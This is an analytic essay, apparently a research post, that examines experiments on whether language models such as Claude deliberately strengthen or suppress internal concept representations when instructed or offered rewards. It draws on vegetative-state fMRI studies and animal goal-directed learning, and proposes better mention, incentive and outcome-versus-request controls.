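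As in the copying task, the experimenters gave an instruction to think about something and measured an internal change, but saw no change in outward behaviour. Greenberg (2007) raised much the same objection in a *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, noting that the last word of each instruction always referred to the thing to be imagined and might have triggered the brain activity unconsciously. Greenberg proposed two further tests. One was a plain statement such as "Sharleen was playing tennis", which mentions tennis but asks for nothing. The other was an instruction that named both activities but asked for only one, such as to imagine visiting the rooms of the patient's home after playing tennis.

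"Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State" compared an instruction to imagine playing tennis with an instruction to relax, so the two conditions also differed in what the words meant. In their *Comment* on the paper, Nachev and Husain (2007) suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". Lindsey ran almost the same think/don't-think comparison on Claude some eighteen years later.

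Nachev and Husain also argued that nobody can speak of a decision without evidence of choice, a criticism that would have applied even if the patient had passed that test. If the scanner had shown no activity, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that the patient was unaware, not that she had refused. No possible result would have counted as her choosing not to cooperate, so the experiment didn't test whether she could choose. The copying task has the same limitation. When a model's aquarium concept doesn't rise, researchers record weak control, and no result would count as the model declining to think about aquariums.

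Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic responses to a word usually last a few seconds, whereas the patient's brain activity continued for the full 30 seconds of each task, until she was cued to rest. They added that the activity was in regions involved in imagery, not in those that process words. They also ran a version of Greenberg's first test, in which a healthy volunteer heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything. The volunteer showed no significant sustained activity in the relevant regions.

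The third reply is the most direct, but it relies on one person with an uninjured brain. An injured brain might respond differently to the same sentence, and the paper reports no such test on the patient. It also doesn't report the "do not imagine" comparison or the sentence naming both activities. Still, the third reply makes a simple word-triggered response less likely, and the argument from duration adds to that. A later commentary, *Cogito ergo sum by MRI*, notes that hearing their own name activates the cortex in some vegetative patients and that this doesn't necessarily reveal conscious experience. This is a fair warning about meaningful words in general, but activation by a name differs considerably from half a minute of activity in a region for planning movement.

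How long a concept stays active is weak evidence of deliberate control in a language model. In a human brain, the effect of a spoken word normally fades unless something sustains it. In a transformer, an attention head can draw on the prompt word as easily at the fiftieth token as at the first, so a concept that stays strong across a whole sentence may result from sustained effort or from a separate retrieval at each token.

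### Answering yes or no with an imagined activity

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues published a better design in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*. They first gave the imagery tasks to 54 patients with severe brain injuries and found that five could produce the expected activity. They then asked one of the five yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around his home for the other. During the scan, the cue to respond was only the word "answer".

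The instructions for every question mentioned both tennis and navigation, and the cue mentioned neither, so the word "tennis" couldn't explain why the patient's brain showed tennis activity after one question and navigation activity after another. For five of the six questions, the brain activity matched the true answer. For the sixth, the researchers found too little activity to tell. Guessing would get five out of five right about 3 percent of the time. The result shows that the activity depended on something the patient knew that wasn't in the instructions, though it doesn't show that he could have refused to answer.

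A similar prompt for a language model might be: "Think about aquariums if 91 is a prime number and about bread if it isn't." Since 91 is 7 times 13, a model that follows the instruction should represent bread more strongly than aquariums. Indiscriminate copying can't explain that difference, because the prompt names each concept once and in almost the same way. Nor can a habit of retrieving whatever follows "think about", since that would favour aquariums.

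The same success would be weaker evidence of deliberate control in a language model than in the patient. Monti's result was persuasive because there was no known unconscious process by which a brain could understand a question, recall the answer and hold the matching image for half a minute. Language models, however, answer questions routinely. A network could work out that 91 isn't prime and use the result to select which of the two words to retrieve, just as it would if the prompt had asked it to write about one of them. The yes/no design rules out explanations based on a word's presence alone, but it doesn't show whether the network selects the concept to meet a goal.

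The dispute about the patients was also about consciousness, which neither the Control reading nor the Priming reading requires. But the logic of the comparisons still applies to language models. Researchers can mention the topic without an instruction, reverse the instruction, name two topics and ask for one, or leave the subject to work out the topic.

No single comparison of this kind separates all the explanations, but several together can narrow them down. The table lists each explanation's predictions for six kinds of evidence. Metacognitive control has no column because its predictions are mostly the same as those of goal-directed control. The predictions would differ when a model has to find out for itself which internal state earns a reward, particularly if the text alone doesn't reveal the answer. The model would then need privileged access, meaning access to a fact about its internal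 state that an observer couldn't infer from its input and output.

| Evidence | Priming reading: indiscriminate copying | Priming reading: context-dependent retrieval | Control reading: goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt mentions the word but gives no instruction | The concept is as strong as under "think about" | The concept is weaker if the wording gives later positions less reason to use the word | Little rise, since the prompt sets no goal |
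| The prompt offers a reward or threatens a punishment | Reward and punishment have the same effect | They differ where the wording resembles familiar requests to discuss or avoid a topic | The concept follows whichever outcome is better, even in unfamiliar wording |
| The concept fades in the last layers | Possible, if preparation for the next word crowds it out | Possible, for the same reason | Expected if the goal is to think of the concept without writing it |
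| The prompt never names the content | No rise | A rise mainly for content closely associated with words in the prompt | A rise even when the model has to work out what the content is |
| The model must discover which internal state earns a reward | No shift toward the target | A shift only if the examples share a theme that the model can pick up from the text | A shift toward whatever earns the reward, within the limits of what the model can detect |
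| Researchers trace the mechanism | Attention to the word is the same under every instruction | Attention to the word depends on the words around it | A representation of the goal drives the concept across many different prompts |

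## Is it enough to mention the word?

If indiscriminate copying explained the whole effect, a prompt that only mentioned aquariums would strengthen the concept as much as one that told the model to think about them. Greenberg proposed a similar test for the brain-injured patient, using a plain statement about tennis with no request. Lindsey ran a version of this test on Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues, including Lindsey, later ran another for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The results seem to conflict, since mentions had little of the effect that instructions had in Lindsey's test but almost as much in the later one.

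### Remarks in place of instructions

Lindsey's control prompts keep the request to copy a sentence and the closing line "Don't write anything else", but they replace the instruction with a remark. Each remark has an affirmative and a negative form:

- "There is [no] such thing as aquariums", placed before the request to write the sentence.
- "I [don't] often think about aquariums", also placed before the request.
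- "For what it's worth, I [don't] often think about aquariums", placed after the request, where the instruction stood in the original prompt.

A fourth remark, beginning "If I think about aquariums", attaches a reward or punishment to the user's own thoughts, so it tests the effect of an incentive as well as the effect of mentioning the word.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the gap between the affirmative and negative forms of the remarks was either absent or much smaller than the gap between the "think" and "don't think" instructions. The replication on 14 open-weight models used the same remarks and also found a much smaller gap than with instructions.

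Lindsey tested whether affirmative or negative wording around the word is enough to produce the gap, and apparently it isn't. The remark "I don't often think about aquariums" is the most useful of the three because the words around the concept are nearly the same as in the instruction. A network that had merely learned to copy less from whatever follows "don't think about" should have responded to both in much the same way. If the gap comes from a retrieval habit, the habit must depend on more than the neighbouring words, perhaps on whether the sentence is a command, whom it addresses, or whether it concerns the text the model is about to write.

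The pairs are not exact opposites, though. "There is such thing as aquariums" isn't quite grammatical, and its negative form is false. In the other two remarks, "often" weakens the negation, because a person who doesn't often think about aquariums may still think about them sometimes. The gap could have shrunk partly because of this weaker contrast.

A more serious limit is that the gap is zero whenever the two numbers are equal, whether both are high or both are low. In each of the three invented cases in the table, the instructions produce a gap of 0.06 in cosine similarity and the remarks produce none.

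| Invented case | "Think about" | "Don't think about" | Affirmative remark | Negative remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mention has the full effect | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A mention leaves a trace | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A mention does almost nothing | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Lindsey's finding about the gaps is compatible with three cases, which have very different consequences for the Priming reading. If mentioning a concept has the full effect, "think about" adds nothing, and the gap between "think about" and "don't think about" exists only because "don't" weakens the concept's representation. If a mention has a smaller effect, that effect accounts for all of the representation under "don't think about", and "think about" adds the rest. If a mention has almost no effect, even "don't think about" strengthens the representation.

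### Four ways of naming a concept

The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues compares levels. They gave Claude models something to hold in mind while copying or reading a text, and looked for it in the J-lens readout. The three families of task were thinking of an item from a category, evaluating an arithmetic expression, and counting the characters in a line. In the first two, a trial counted as a hit if the target ranked first in the readout at any layer and position.

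Instructions to think about the target produced hits on a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to be higher in larger models. Instructions to ignore the target still produced some hits, but far fewer. With no instruction, the rate was about zero, which Gurnee and colleagues took to confirm that the prompt's context doesn't bring up the target by itself.

A rate near zero in that baseline shows that the copied sentence doesn't suggest the target and that the lens doesn't list it by chance. But the no-instruction prompt never names the target, so the baseline can't rule out priming, in which the word alone would have the same effect as the full instruction.

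An appendix to the same paper supplies the missing comparison. It has four kinds of prompt, each in five to eight phrasings, and their typical wordings are:

- Focus: "Concentrate on X while you write."
- Ignore: "X is irrelevant to this task."
- Don't think: "Whatever you do, do not think about X."
- Mention: the prompt names X somewhere and gives no instruction about it.

In the category and arithmetic tasks, merely mentioning the target put it in the J-space on most trials. An instruction to "focus" on it raised that rate only modestly. "Don't think" left the target at roughly the mention rate, while "ignore" brought it well below that rate in every model. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that any mention of a concept strongly primes the model. They compare the failure of "don't think" to a finding about people, recounted in *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025),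 that trying to suppress a thought can make it more accessible.

The counting task behaved differently under every kind of prompt, and it was scored differently, by the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the line's true width. The focus phrasings ranged from a direct request to count the characters to a vaguer one to figure out the column number, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 14 to 56 percent depending on the phrasing. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the task is harder to perform and specify than the others. We can learn little about mentions from it, but the fourfold spread between versions of the same instruction is a reason not to rely on small differences between conditions.

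On the J-lens, then, a mention looks like the first case in the invented table, or close to it, with the word alone producing most of the effect. If that were also true of concept vectors, Lindsey's results would mean that the affirmative and negative remarks both strengthened the concept about as much as "think about" did, and there would be no contradiction. But the four-condition experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first seems, because of how it counts hits.

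### A score that fills up quickly

A target needs to rank first only once, anywhere in the copied text and at any layer, for the trial to count. Every trial offers many chances. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a trial has 60 cells (combinations of layer and position), that the cells are independent, and that the target ranks first in each with probability p. The chance of at least one hit is then

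P(hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^60

| Chance per cell | Share of trials with a hit |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 99.8% |

A prompt that doubled the target's frequency from 5 to 10 percent of cells would raise the score by less than five percentage points. The score understates differences even below the ceiling. Under these assumptions, a rise from 85 to 95 percent of trials means that the share of cells in which the target ranked first rose from about 3.1 to 4.9 percent, an increase of more than half.

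The number of cells is probably larger than 60. Gurnee and colleagues report results at 25 evenly spaced layers, and a short sentence has about ten tokens, which would give about 250 cells. But the cells aren't independent. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so a word that ranks first at one layer will often rank first at the next, and the hits come in clusters. Clustering slows the saturation but doesn't remove it. How much saturation affected the results depends on how close the mention rate was to the ceiling, and "most trials" could mean a wide range of rates.

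Some indirect evidence suggests that the J-lens score misses real differences. In every model that Lindsey and the replication tested, "think about" scored higher on cosine similarity than "don't think about". On the J-lens score, "don't think" is close to "mention" and "focus" is modestly higher, so the contrast nearly disappears. Saturation would be a simple explanation, but the difference between the results could also arise because Gurnee and colleagues tested later Claude models, used more emphatic wording and measured something different. A better score would settle the question, such as the share of cells in which the target ranks first or its average rank over the sentence. Gurnee and colleagues have released their prompts and a version of the lens for open-weight models, so outsiders could at least try such a score on those models.

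Saturation can make two high rates look alike, so the finding that "focus" barely exceeds "mention" is weak evidence that the two are equally strong. The same goes for "don't think" and "mention". But saturation can't lower a rate, so it doesn't explain the drop from "mention" to "ignore", which may even be larger than it looks. In the 60-cell illustration, halving the hit rate from 90 to 45 percent would require the target's frequency per cell to fall by almost a factor of four.

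### The same wording on concept vectors

The replication also tested these wordings on open-weight models, using concept vectors. The prompts included "Concentrate on X while you write", "X is irrelevant to this task" and "Whatever you do, do not think about X". They produced no larger gap than Lindsey's plain "think about" and "don't think about". If calling a concept irrelevant generally suppressed it better than saying not to think about it, the gap should have widened here too.

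Claude may respond to this wording while the open-weight models don't, or the wording may mostly affect the J-space. Nobody has distinguished between these two possibilities. The J-space part of a concept vector is so small that an instruction that erased only that part could remove the word from the J-lens readout while barely changing a measurement made with concept vectors.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues makes this more plausible. They gave a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was written in Python. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the property's name, such as "python", by several standard deviations in the J-lens readout. They also built a probe for each property, a direction that separates texts with the property from texts without it, and removed the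 part of it that lies in J-space. On this probe, the instruction moved the activations by about one standard deviation or less, compared with three to six for text that really had the property.

So an instruction can change the J-lens readout a lot while a representation outside the J-space hardly changes. The probe detects whether a text is Python, which is narrower than whether the model is representing the topic of Python, so the result doesn't conflict with the rises that Lindsey found using concept vectors. It also doesn't show that the model was imagining anything, because the instruction names Python and the experiment has no prompt that merely mentions it for comparison. The four-condition experiment suggests that a mention alone might have raised "python" in the readout.

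The two measures also seem to give different results for prohibitions. In the open-weight models that Kowalski and colleagues tested, "do not think about" mostly returned the concept's projection to about its no-instruction level. With "don't think" on the J-lens in Claude, the target's rate stayed close to the rate for a mere mention and far above the rate for prompts that never named it. The models and scoring differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that there is no single answer to how much a mention does. Putting a word in the prompt may readily dispose a model to say it while adding little to the rest of the representation.

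This also limits what we can conclude about the original effect from the mention result. Lindsey measured the think/don't-think gap with concept vectors, while the strongest evidence that mentions are enough comes from the J-lens. A simple experiment would connect them by measuring average cosine similarity under "think", "don't think" and a bare mention, and reporting the levels as well as the gaps. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came close to this in their picture experiment, but they had no prompt that only mentions the object, so we can't tell how much of the rise under "imagine" came from the object's name.

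### Why "irrelevant" matters more than "don't"

The best evidence in these experiments against a pure priming account is that a concept can be suppressed below the level a bare mention produces. "X is irrelevant to this task" puts X in the prompt just as a bare mention does, yet the concept ends up weaker, so at least part of a mention's effect must depend on the words around it. The scoring problem doesn't affect this argument, because saturation can't produce a drop. The gap between "think about" and "don't think about" is easier to reconcile with priming, since the trace under "don't think" could be automatic, with "think about" merely adding to it.

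Context-dependent retrieval also predicts the drop, so the drop does not establish that the model is pursuing a goal. If the prompt calls a word irrelevant, later positions should retrieve it less. The order of the conditions fits retrieval better than it fits the Control reading. "Whatever you do, do not think about X" emphatically sets a goal about the thought itself, while "X is irrelevant to this task" gives no order about thoughts. If the model were adjusting its representation to meet the goal in the prompt, the prohibition should have weakened the concept's representation at least as much as the remark did, but it weakened it less.

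A defender of the Control reading could reply that the model had the goal of not thinking about X and failed to achieve it, as people also do. To avoid thinking about X, a system may have to keep X available so that it can check for it. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model failed to keep a forbidden concept out of the J-space, words such as "damn" and "failed" appeared in the readout beside the concept, which could be a sign of such checking. But stories about people trying not to think of something are usually about people failing, so a model trained on them could also associate the prohibition with failure without having monitored anything.

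A bare mention may also imply that the word is relevant. People don't usually name aquariums in the middle of a request for no reason, so readers tend to assume that the word has some bearing on the task. A language model trained on human writing may well treat an unexplained word the same way. If so, the high rate under "mention" already includes some context-dependent retrieval, and "X is irrelevant" works by cancelling the assumption of relevance. The rate under "ignore" would then be a better estimate of indiscriminate copying. The "ignore" rate was still above zero, so some copying may remain, but it would be much less than the "mention" results suggest.

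This would also explain the results for Lindsey's remarks. "There is no such thing as aquariums" is negative, but it doesn't make aquariums any less relevant to the request than "There is such thing as aquariums" does. How often the user thinks about aquariums also matters little to the request. If retrieval depends on relevance and not on polarity, the two remarks in each pair should differ little in their effect, which is roughly what Lindsey and the replication found. The explanation is a guess that combines results from different models and measures, but an experimenter could test it by putting "X is irrelevant to this task" and "X is relevant to this task" into otherwise identical prompts.

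### What a fair mention would look like

A mention control is easy to get wrong. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes to estimate from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a concept was present. For the white bear, one of their 17 concepts, the prompt asked for a description of an arctic environment and then added either nothing, "Do not mention white bear" or "Include white bear in the description". At the tokens associated with each concept, the average score at layer 16 was 0.26 with nothing added, 0.83 with the instruction not to mention the concept, and 0.90 with the instruction to include it, which they call direct mention.

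That test compares two opposite instructions, much like "think" and "don't think". "Include white bear in the description" tells the model to write about the bear, and the models named the concept in 48 percent of their replies to such prompts. Because the test has no bare mention, it can't show how little a prohibition achieves compared with one. Reading the activations at the concept's own tokens also makes a high score unsurprising, since a network that has just read "white bear" will almost certainly represent a white bear there.

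Their results at the last token show how much position can matter. At layer 3, the average score was 0.67 when the prompt prohibited mentioning the concept, 0.37 when it said to include the concept, and 0.39 when it never named it. The prohibition probably scored higher because of word order. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept's name, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with an unrelated word, so early in the network the last token is next to the name in one prompt and several words away in the other. Ramnauth and Scassellati don't claim that suppression makes a concept stronger overall. They describe scores as generally highest for mention, somewhat lower for suppression and much lower when the concept is absent.

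Mann and colleagues measured how likely nine open models were to write a word after being told not to mention it, with up to 1,024 tokens of other text in between. Their neutral prompt leaves out the whole prohibition, including the word itself, so any increase over the neutral prompt could come from naming the word. They also found that the forbidden word was often more likely soon after the prohibition than after long stretches of other text, but a recent mention might have the same effect without a prohibition.

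A mention control that could separate the readings would have to match the instruction in at least four respects:

- Position. The word should stand at the same distance from the copied sentence, with similar text in between, because attention may depend on both. Lindsey's "For what it's worth" remark comes closest to this.
- Grammar. "Some people think about aquariums while they write sentences" keeps the verb and object of the instruction and removes the command. "There is such thing as aquariums" changes nearly everything at once.
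- Number of mentions. Each repetition gives later positions another place to copy the word from, so every prompt should contain it exactly once.
- Measure. Both prompts need the same score at the same tokens and layers, preferably an average over the sentence, since picking the best cell or the best layer can hide a difference or exaggerate one.

Greenberg's other proposal, an instruction that names both activities and asks for only one, would avoid most of these problems. A prompt for a language model might read, "Here are two words: aquariums, bread. Think about the second while you write the sentence." It names each word once, in the same grammatical role, and swapping their order across trials would balance out position. The word the model isn't asked to think about then serves as a control for mention, measured in the same activations. Experimenters would have to measure projection as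 well as cosine similarity, because a large increase in the representation of bread could by itself lower the cosine similarity for aquariums. They could also test a version that keeps the two words but removes the request. If the representation of aquariums were stronger in that version, the request to think about bread would have weakened a concept that the prompt neither forbade nor called irrelevant.

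## Do rewards and threats work as well as instructions?

A promise of reward falls somewhere between a bare mention of aquariums, which gives a model no reason to think about them, and an instruction to think about them. "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" gives the model a reason but doesn't order it to do anything. If the concept still grows stronger, the model seems to be thinking about aquariums for the sake of the reward, which is roughly the Control reading.

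Lindsey put such sentences where the instruction had been and left the rest of the copying prompt alone. Each began "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence" and ended with one outcome from these pairs:

- "you will be rewarded" or "you will be punished"
- "I will be happy" or "I will be sad"
- "I will donate to charity" or "I will donate to terrorist organizations"

In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept was stronger with the good outcomes than with the bad ones, and the results looked very similar to those for "think" and "don't think". In the replication on 14 open-weight models, this gap was somewhat smaller than with instructions but much larger than with remarks that only mentioned the word.

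Word order makes this result more informative than it appears. In "Don't think about aquariums", the negation comes before the noun, so it can change what the network stores at the noun's position, perhaps leaving less for later positions to copy. In the promises and threats, the outcome comes after the noun. Information moves only forward, so the activations at "aquariums" are identical whether the sentence goes on to promise a reward or threaten a punishment. The difference has to arise at "rewarded" or later, where the network must connect the outcome to a word many positions back. Copying less from nouns that follow "don't" wouldn't explain this difference.

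### Two criteria from animal learning

Psychologists have long had to judge whether an animal's action serves a goal without being able to ask the animal. A rat may press a lever to get food, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press out of habit. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe two criteria, which they credit to Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A goal-directed action depends on how much the animal values the outcome and on its knowledge that the action causes that outcome.

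Balleine and Dickinson tested both in rats that had learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. To change the value of one food, they let the rats eat a lot of it. They then let the rats choose between the two actions but delivered no food for either, so the rats couldn't learn anything new. The rats preferred the action that had earned the other food. To change the causal connection, the experimenters made one of the foods as likely to arrive without its action as with it. The rats then performed that action less.

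An animal can pass one test and fail the other. Griffiths and colleagues report that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps reward influence action, adjust poorly when a food loses its value but adjust normally when an action stops affecting the outcome.

The same review describes the value of an action as the product of these two factors. One way to write this is

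B = V × [P(O | act) − P(O | no act)]

where V is the worth of the outcome O, and the bracket is how much the action changes the probability of O. A rat that has eaten its fill has a V near zero for that food, and free food makes the bracket zero. Either way, the action brings no benefit.

In Lindsey's pairs, V is positive for the promises and negative for the threats, while the bracket stays the same. The prompt doesn't state that a model will miss the reward if it doesn't think about aquariums, but people usually infer this. Beller (2002), in *Conditional Promises and Threats*, gave 40 students stories about a boy who makes an offer such as "If you lend me your bike, then I will help you with your homework." When asked to pick what followed from the offer or threat, 34 chose the version with both halves reversed, which in this example means that the boy won't help if he isn't lent the bike.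 If a language model reads the promise in the same way, the bracket is close to 1.

### Changing "you" to "I"

One of Lindsey's controls keeps the reward or punishment but makes it depend on the user's thoughts instead of the model's: "If **I** think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" (or "punished"). The model therefore can't affect the outcome by thinking about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the gap between reward and punishment shrank considerably or disappeared. The replication found a similar result with this control.

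By the two criteria, the concept's strength seems to vary with both the value of the outcome and the model's part in bringing it about. This supports the Control reading more strongly than any result from comparing "think" with "don't think".

The control, in which the user does the thinking, is also better matched than the other prompts that mention the word without an instruction. "Aquariums" appears once, after the same verb and at the same distance from the end of the prompt. The outcome words, "rewarded" and "punished", are also the same. If pleasant words simply drew attention to nearby words and unpleasant words diverted it, without the model pursuing anything, the gap should have stayed the same size.

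The answer covers only one of the three pairs, since Lindsey lists no "If I" version for happiness and sadness or for the donations. "Terrorist organizations" is much more striking than "punished" and could affect attention differently. But it would be odd if word associations explained the other two pairs and not the one Lindsey checked.

Changing the pronoun also doesn't rule out a learned habit. A network that has learned to retrieve more of whatever follows "you think about" would respond less to "I think about". This habit alone could not produce the gap between the promise and the threat, because both contain "you". The network would also have to use the outcome word, treating a concept as relevant if the sentence assigns it to the model and then ends with a good outcome. This is a fairly elaborate form of context-dependent retrieval, but a network trained on a very large amount of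 text might have learned it.

### A promise can work as a request

A more serious problem is that the listener can tell from a promise or threat what the speaker wants. Fillenbaum describes conditional promises and threats, such as "If you fix the car I'll give you $100", as attempts to get someone to act. In Beller's more detailed analysis of the motive, the speaker wants something done and expects the listener not to do it unprompted. The speaker either promises to reward the behaviour they want or threatens to punish the behaviour they don't want.

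On this analysis, "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" is a polite way of saying "think about aquariums", and the threat is a way of saying "don't think about aquariums". A user who says "I will be happy" makes the request almost openly. A model could respond to the implied request and give no weight to the reward.

Beller does distinguish a promise from an order. A promise obliges the speaker, while the listener "may cooperate, but he need not". In both cases, though, the listener can see what the speaker wants. Beller's experiment supports the link between wish and wording only indirectly. The stories told the students what the boy wanted and whether he meant to promise or threaten, and 36 of the 40 then chose the expected sentence. They didn't have to infer his wishes from the sentence alone, though few people would find that difficult.

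The "If I" control can't rule out this objection. Changing the pronoun, as in "If I think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", removes both the implied request and the model's influence over the outcome. The gap should therefore shrink whether the model was following the request or trying to influence the outcome. All three pairs have a similar weakness, because the better outcome is always the one the user appears to want.

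Even if the objection is right, the effect may not be priming. A model might strengthen a concept to satisfy the user, which would also be a goal. But the incentive results would no longer be independent evidence. They would show again that models respond to requests, here worded less directly, and the smaller gap in open-weight models would fit the idea that a hint is weaker than an order.

Lindsey argues that the near-identical results for instructions and incentives suggest a fairly general mechanism that marks some words as worth attending to. He suspects that it developed for cases in which someone instructs a model, or offers it an incentive, to talk about a topic, and that "think about" uses the same mechanism. Context-dependent retrieval would predict a single mechanism for instructions and incentives. But a model that represented "thinking about aquariums" as its current goal could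 also use a single mechanism, because instructions and incentives could both set that goal. Similar results are therefore compatible with both readings.

Lindsey doesn't single out any pair of prompts as having a larger effect, even though a donation to terrorists is far worse than a disappointed user. This is only weak evidence against the Control reading. A model that cares about outcomes might respond more strongly when more is at stake, but the size of a reward should matter mainly when the model has to give something up to get it. In the copying task, the model can think about aquariums without giving anything up, so even a small reward is reason enough to do it.

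### The reward never arrives

The model never receives the promised reward in these experiments. Each trial ends after it writes one sentence, so it has no chance to learn whether thinking about aquariums earns the reward. By contrast, Balleine and Dickinson's rats had earned both foods many times before the test.

The model received no reward during the test, but that isn't a flaw in itself, since the rats got no food during their test either. People don't always need to experience a change in value to respond to it. In one experiment that Griffiths and colleagues review, participants saw a red X over a picture that predicted an outcome, meaning that the outcome was now worthless. That was enough to reduce activity in a brain region that tracks value. A system that understands language might similarly act on a stated reward. So the missing reward doesn't rule out that the model acts on a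 goal, but the results show only how it responds to a sentence about an outcome, when it has no particular evidence that the sentence is true.

It is doubtful that promises of this kind affect language models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models on six tasks, some with incentives built into the task's scoring and others with incentives that were only stated. The stated incentives appeared to have no effect on the models' behavior. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance for one task, in which models sorted an inbox, and the results confirmed it.

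If the same is true of Claude in the copying task, a stated reward would be a poor explanation of why the aquarium concept grows stronger, and an implied request would be a better one. The comparison is loose, because those tasks measured outward behaviour and gave models other things to consider. A verbal reward might influence a choice that has no downside even if it is too weak to change a decision about an inbox.

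A smaller experiment on outputs found some effect of verbal incentives. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS 20B the same arithmetic and date problems with a promise of praise either for hedging when uncertain or for confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5 to 16.7 percent of runs under the first promise and 4.2 percent under the second. With 24 runs per condition, that is three or four hedged answers compared with one, so the paper's word "reliably" is too strong. The prompts also named the behaviour they rewarded, so it is again hard to tell whether the model was responding to an incentive or a request.

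Other experiments, reported in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) and *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), give a model real feedback. After every reply, it receives a score computed from its own activations. This tests learning from outcomes much more directly, but the model is told to maximise the score (or, in some sessions of the second paper, to minimise it), so the experiments don't show whether a reward can motivate it without an instruction.

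### Separating the outcome from the wording

A sharper test would reward the model for not thinking about the word. Adding this to Lindsey's original pair gives four prompts. The table shows how strong the concept should be under each prompt if the network responded only to the outcome word, only to "don't", or to what the whole sentence makes desirable.

| Prompt | Only "rewarded" or "punished" matters | Only "don't" matters | The whole sentence matters |
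|---|---|---|---|
| "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| "If you think about aquariums, you will be punished" | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| "If you don't think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| "If you don't think about aquariums, you will be punished" | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Animal researchers use a similar design. Pigeons peck at a lit key that predicts food, even when pecking has no effect on whether the food comes. In a variant described in *Animal emotion*, pecking the key cancels the food. A bird that pecked in order to eat should stop, but pigeons tend to keep pecking, which suggests that the light triggers the peck.

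Failure on such a test can be hard to interpret, as a dispute over chicks shows. The chicks kept approaching a food bowl even though this was the wrong way to get the food. Heyes and Dickinson thought such persistence counted against the idea that an animal acts on beliefs about what its actions will achieve. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30 percent of the time, so they might have believed that approaching worked.

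For a language model, the connection is explicit in the prompt, so a mistaken belief is less likely and inability is the greater worry. A model might try to earn the reward for not thinking about aquariums but fail to weaken a concept that the prompt has just named. The last prompt in the table is therefore the most useful. It contains both "don't" and "punished", but the model gets the better outcome by strengthening the concept, which nearly every model can do on command. If the concept rose as much under this prompt as under a plain promise, neither word by itself could explain a weaker concept under the other prompts.

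Another version, closer to the free-food experiment, would be "You will be rewarded whether or not you think about aquariums." This keeps the words "you think about aquariums" but removes the benefit of doing so, so it could show whether the pronoun caused the drop in the "If I" control.

Invented names would help test the value criterion. The prompt might define a "dax" as a donation to a children's hospital and a "wug" as a donation to terrorists, and then say, "If you think about aquariums, there will be a dax." Swapping the two definitions would change the outcome's value without changing the sentence about aquariums. This is closer to Balleine and Dickinson's experiment than replacing "rewarded" with "punished" is, because they kept the rats' food the same and changed only its value.

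None of these designs separates the effect of the outcome from the effect of the request. That requires a prompt in which the two conflict, such as "I'd like you to think about aquariums, but a hospital will receive a donation only if you think about bread." If bread came out stronger, the direct request could not explain it, although the model might still reason that the user would prefer the donation. If aquariums came out stronger, the model might be indifferent to the hospital, or its training might have taught it to put the user's instructions first. Varying the size of the donation would help, because following the request would now mean losing the donation. If the balance shifted steadily toward bread as the donation grew from one dollar to a million, a fixed habit of following requests would not explain the shift well.

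Nobody seems to have run any of these tests on the representation of a named concept. The benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues varies only instructions and includes no rewards or threats. Its code is public and its prompts share a fixed frame with a slot for the instruction, so adding rewards and threats would mostly mean writing new sentences for that slot.

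## Does fading in the last layers show that the model is holding back?

Orders and rewards both produce a gap between the think and don't-think conditions in the second half of the network, and this gap usually narrows toward the end. Lindsey found that by the last layer, the concept's representation had returned to baseline in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but stayed above baseline in all the Claude 3 models.

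Lindsey calls the first pattern a silent representation and the second a motor impulse. The names reflect the last layer's role in choosing the next token. A concept still present there could affect the choice. Lindsey suggests the newer Claude models may distinguish more clearly between thinking about a word and saying it.

The fading could mean that Opus 4.1 calls up the concept and then holds it back, much as a person thinking about aquariums while copying out a sentence has to keep the word off the page. That would favour the Control reading. Lindsey comes close to this interpretation when he asks how the model "knows to suppress" the concept, but he then offers a simpler explanation. A more capable model may be more confident about the next word, and its representation of that word may drown out everything else.

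### How a concept can fade when nothing removes it

The drowning-out explanation works because cosine similarity measures a concept's component relative to the length of the whole activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and its component along the concept vector is 3, so the cosine is 3/10 = 0.30. A later layer then adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to both the activation and the concept vector. The new length is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4, and the cosine is 3/22.4, or about 0.13. The representation strength has fallen by more than half, but the concept's component is still 3.

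The same addition narrows the gap between "think" and "don't think". If the component under "don't think" is 1, the cosines are 0.30 for "think" and 0.10 for "don't think" before the addition, and about 0.13 and 0.04 after it. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.09.

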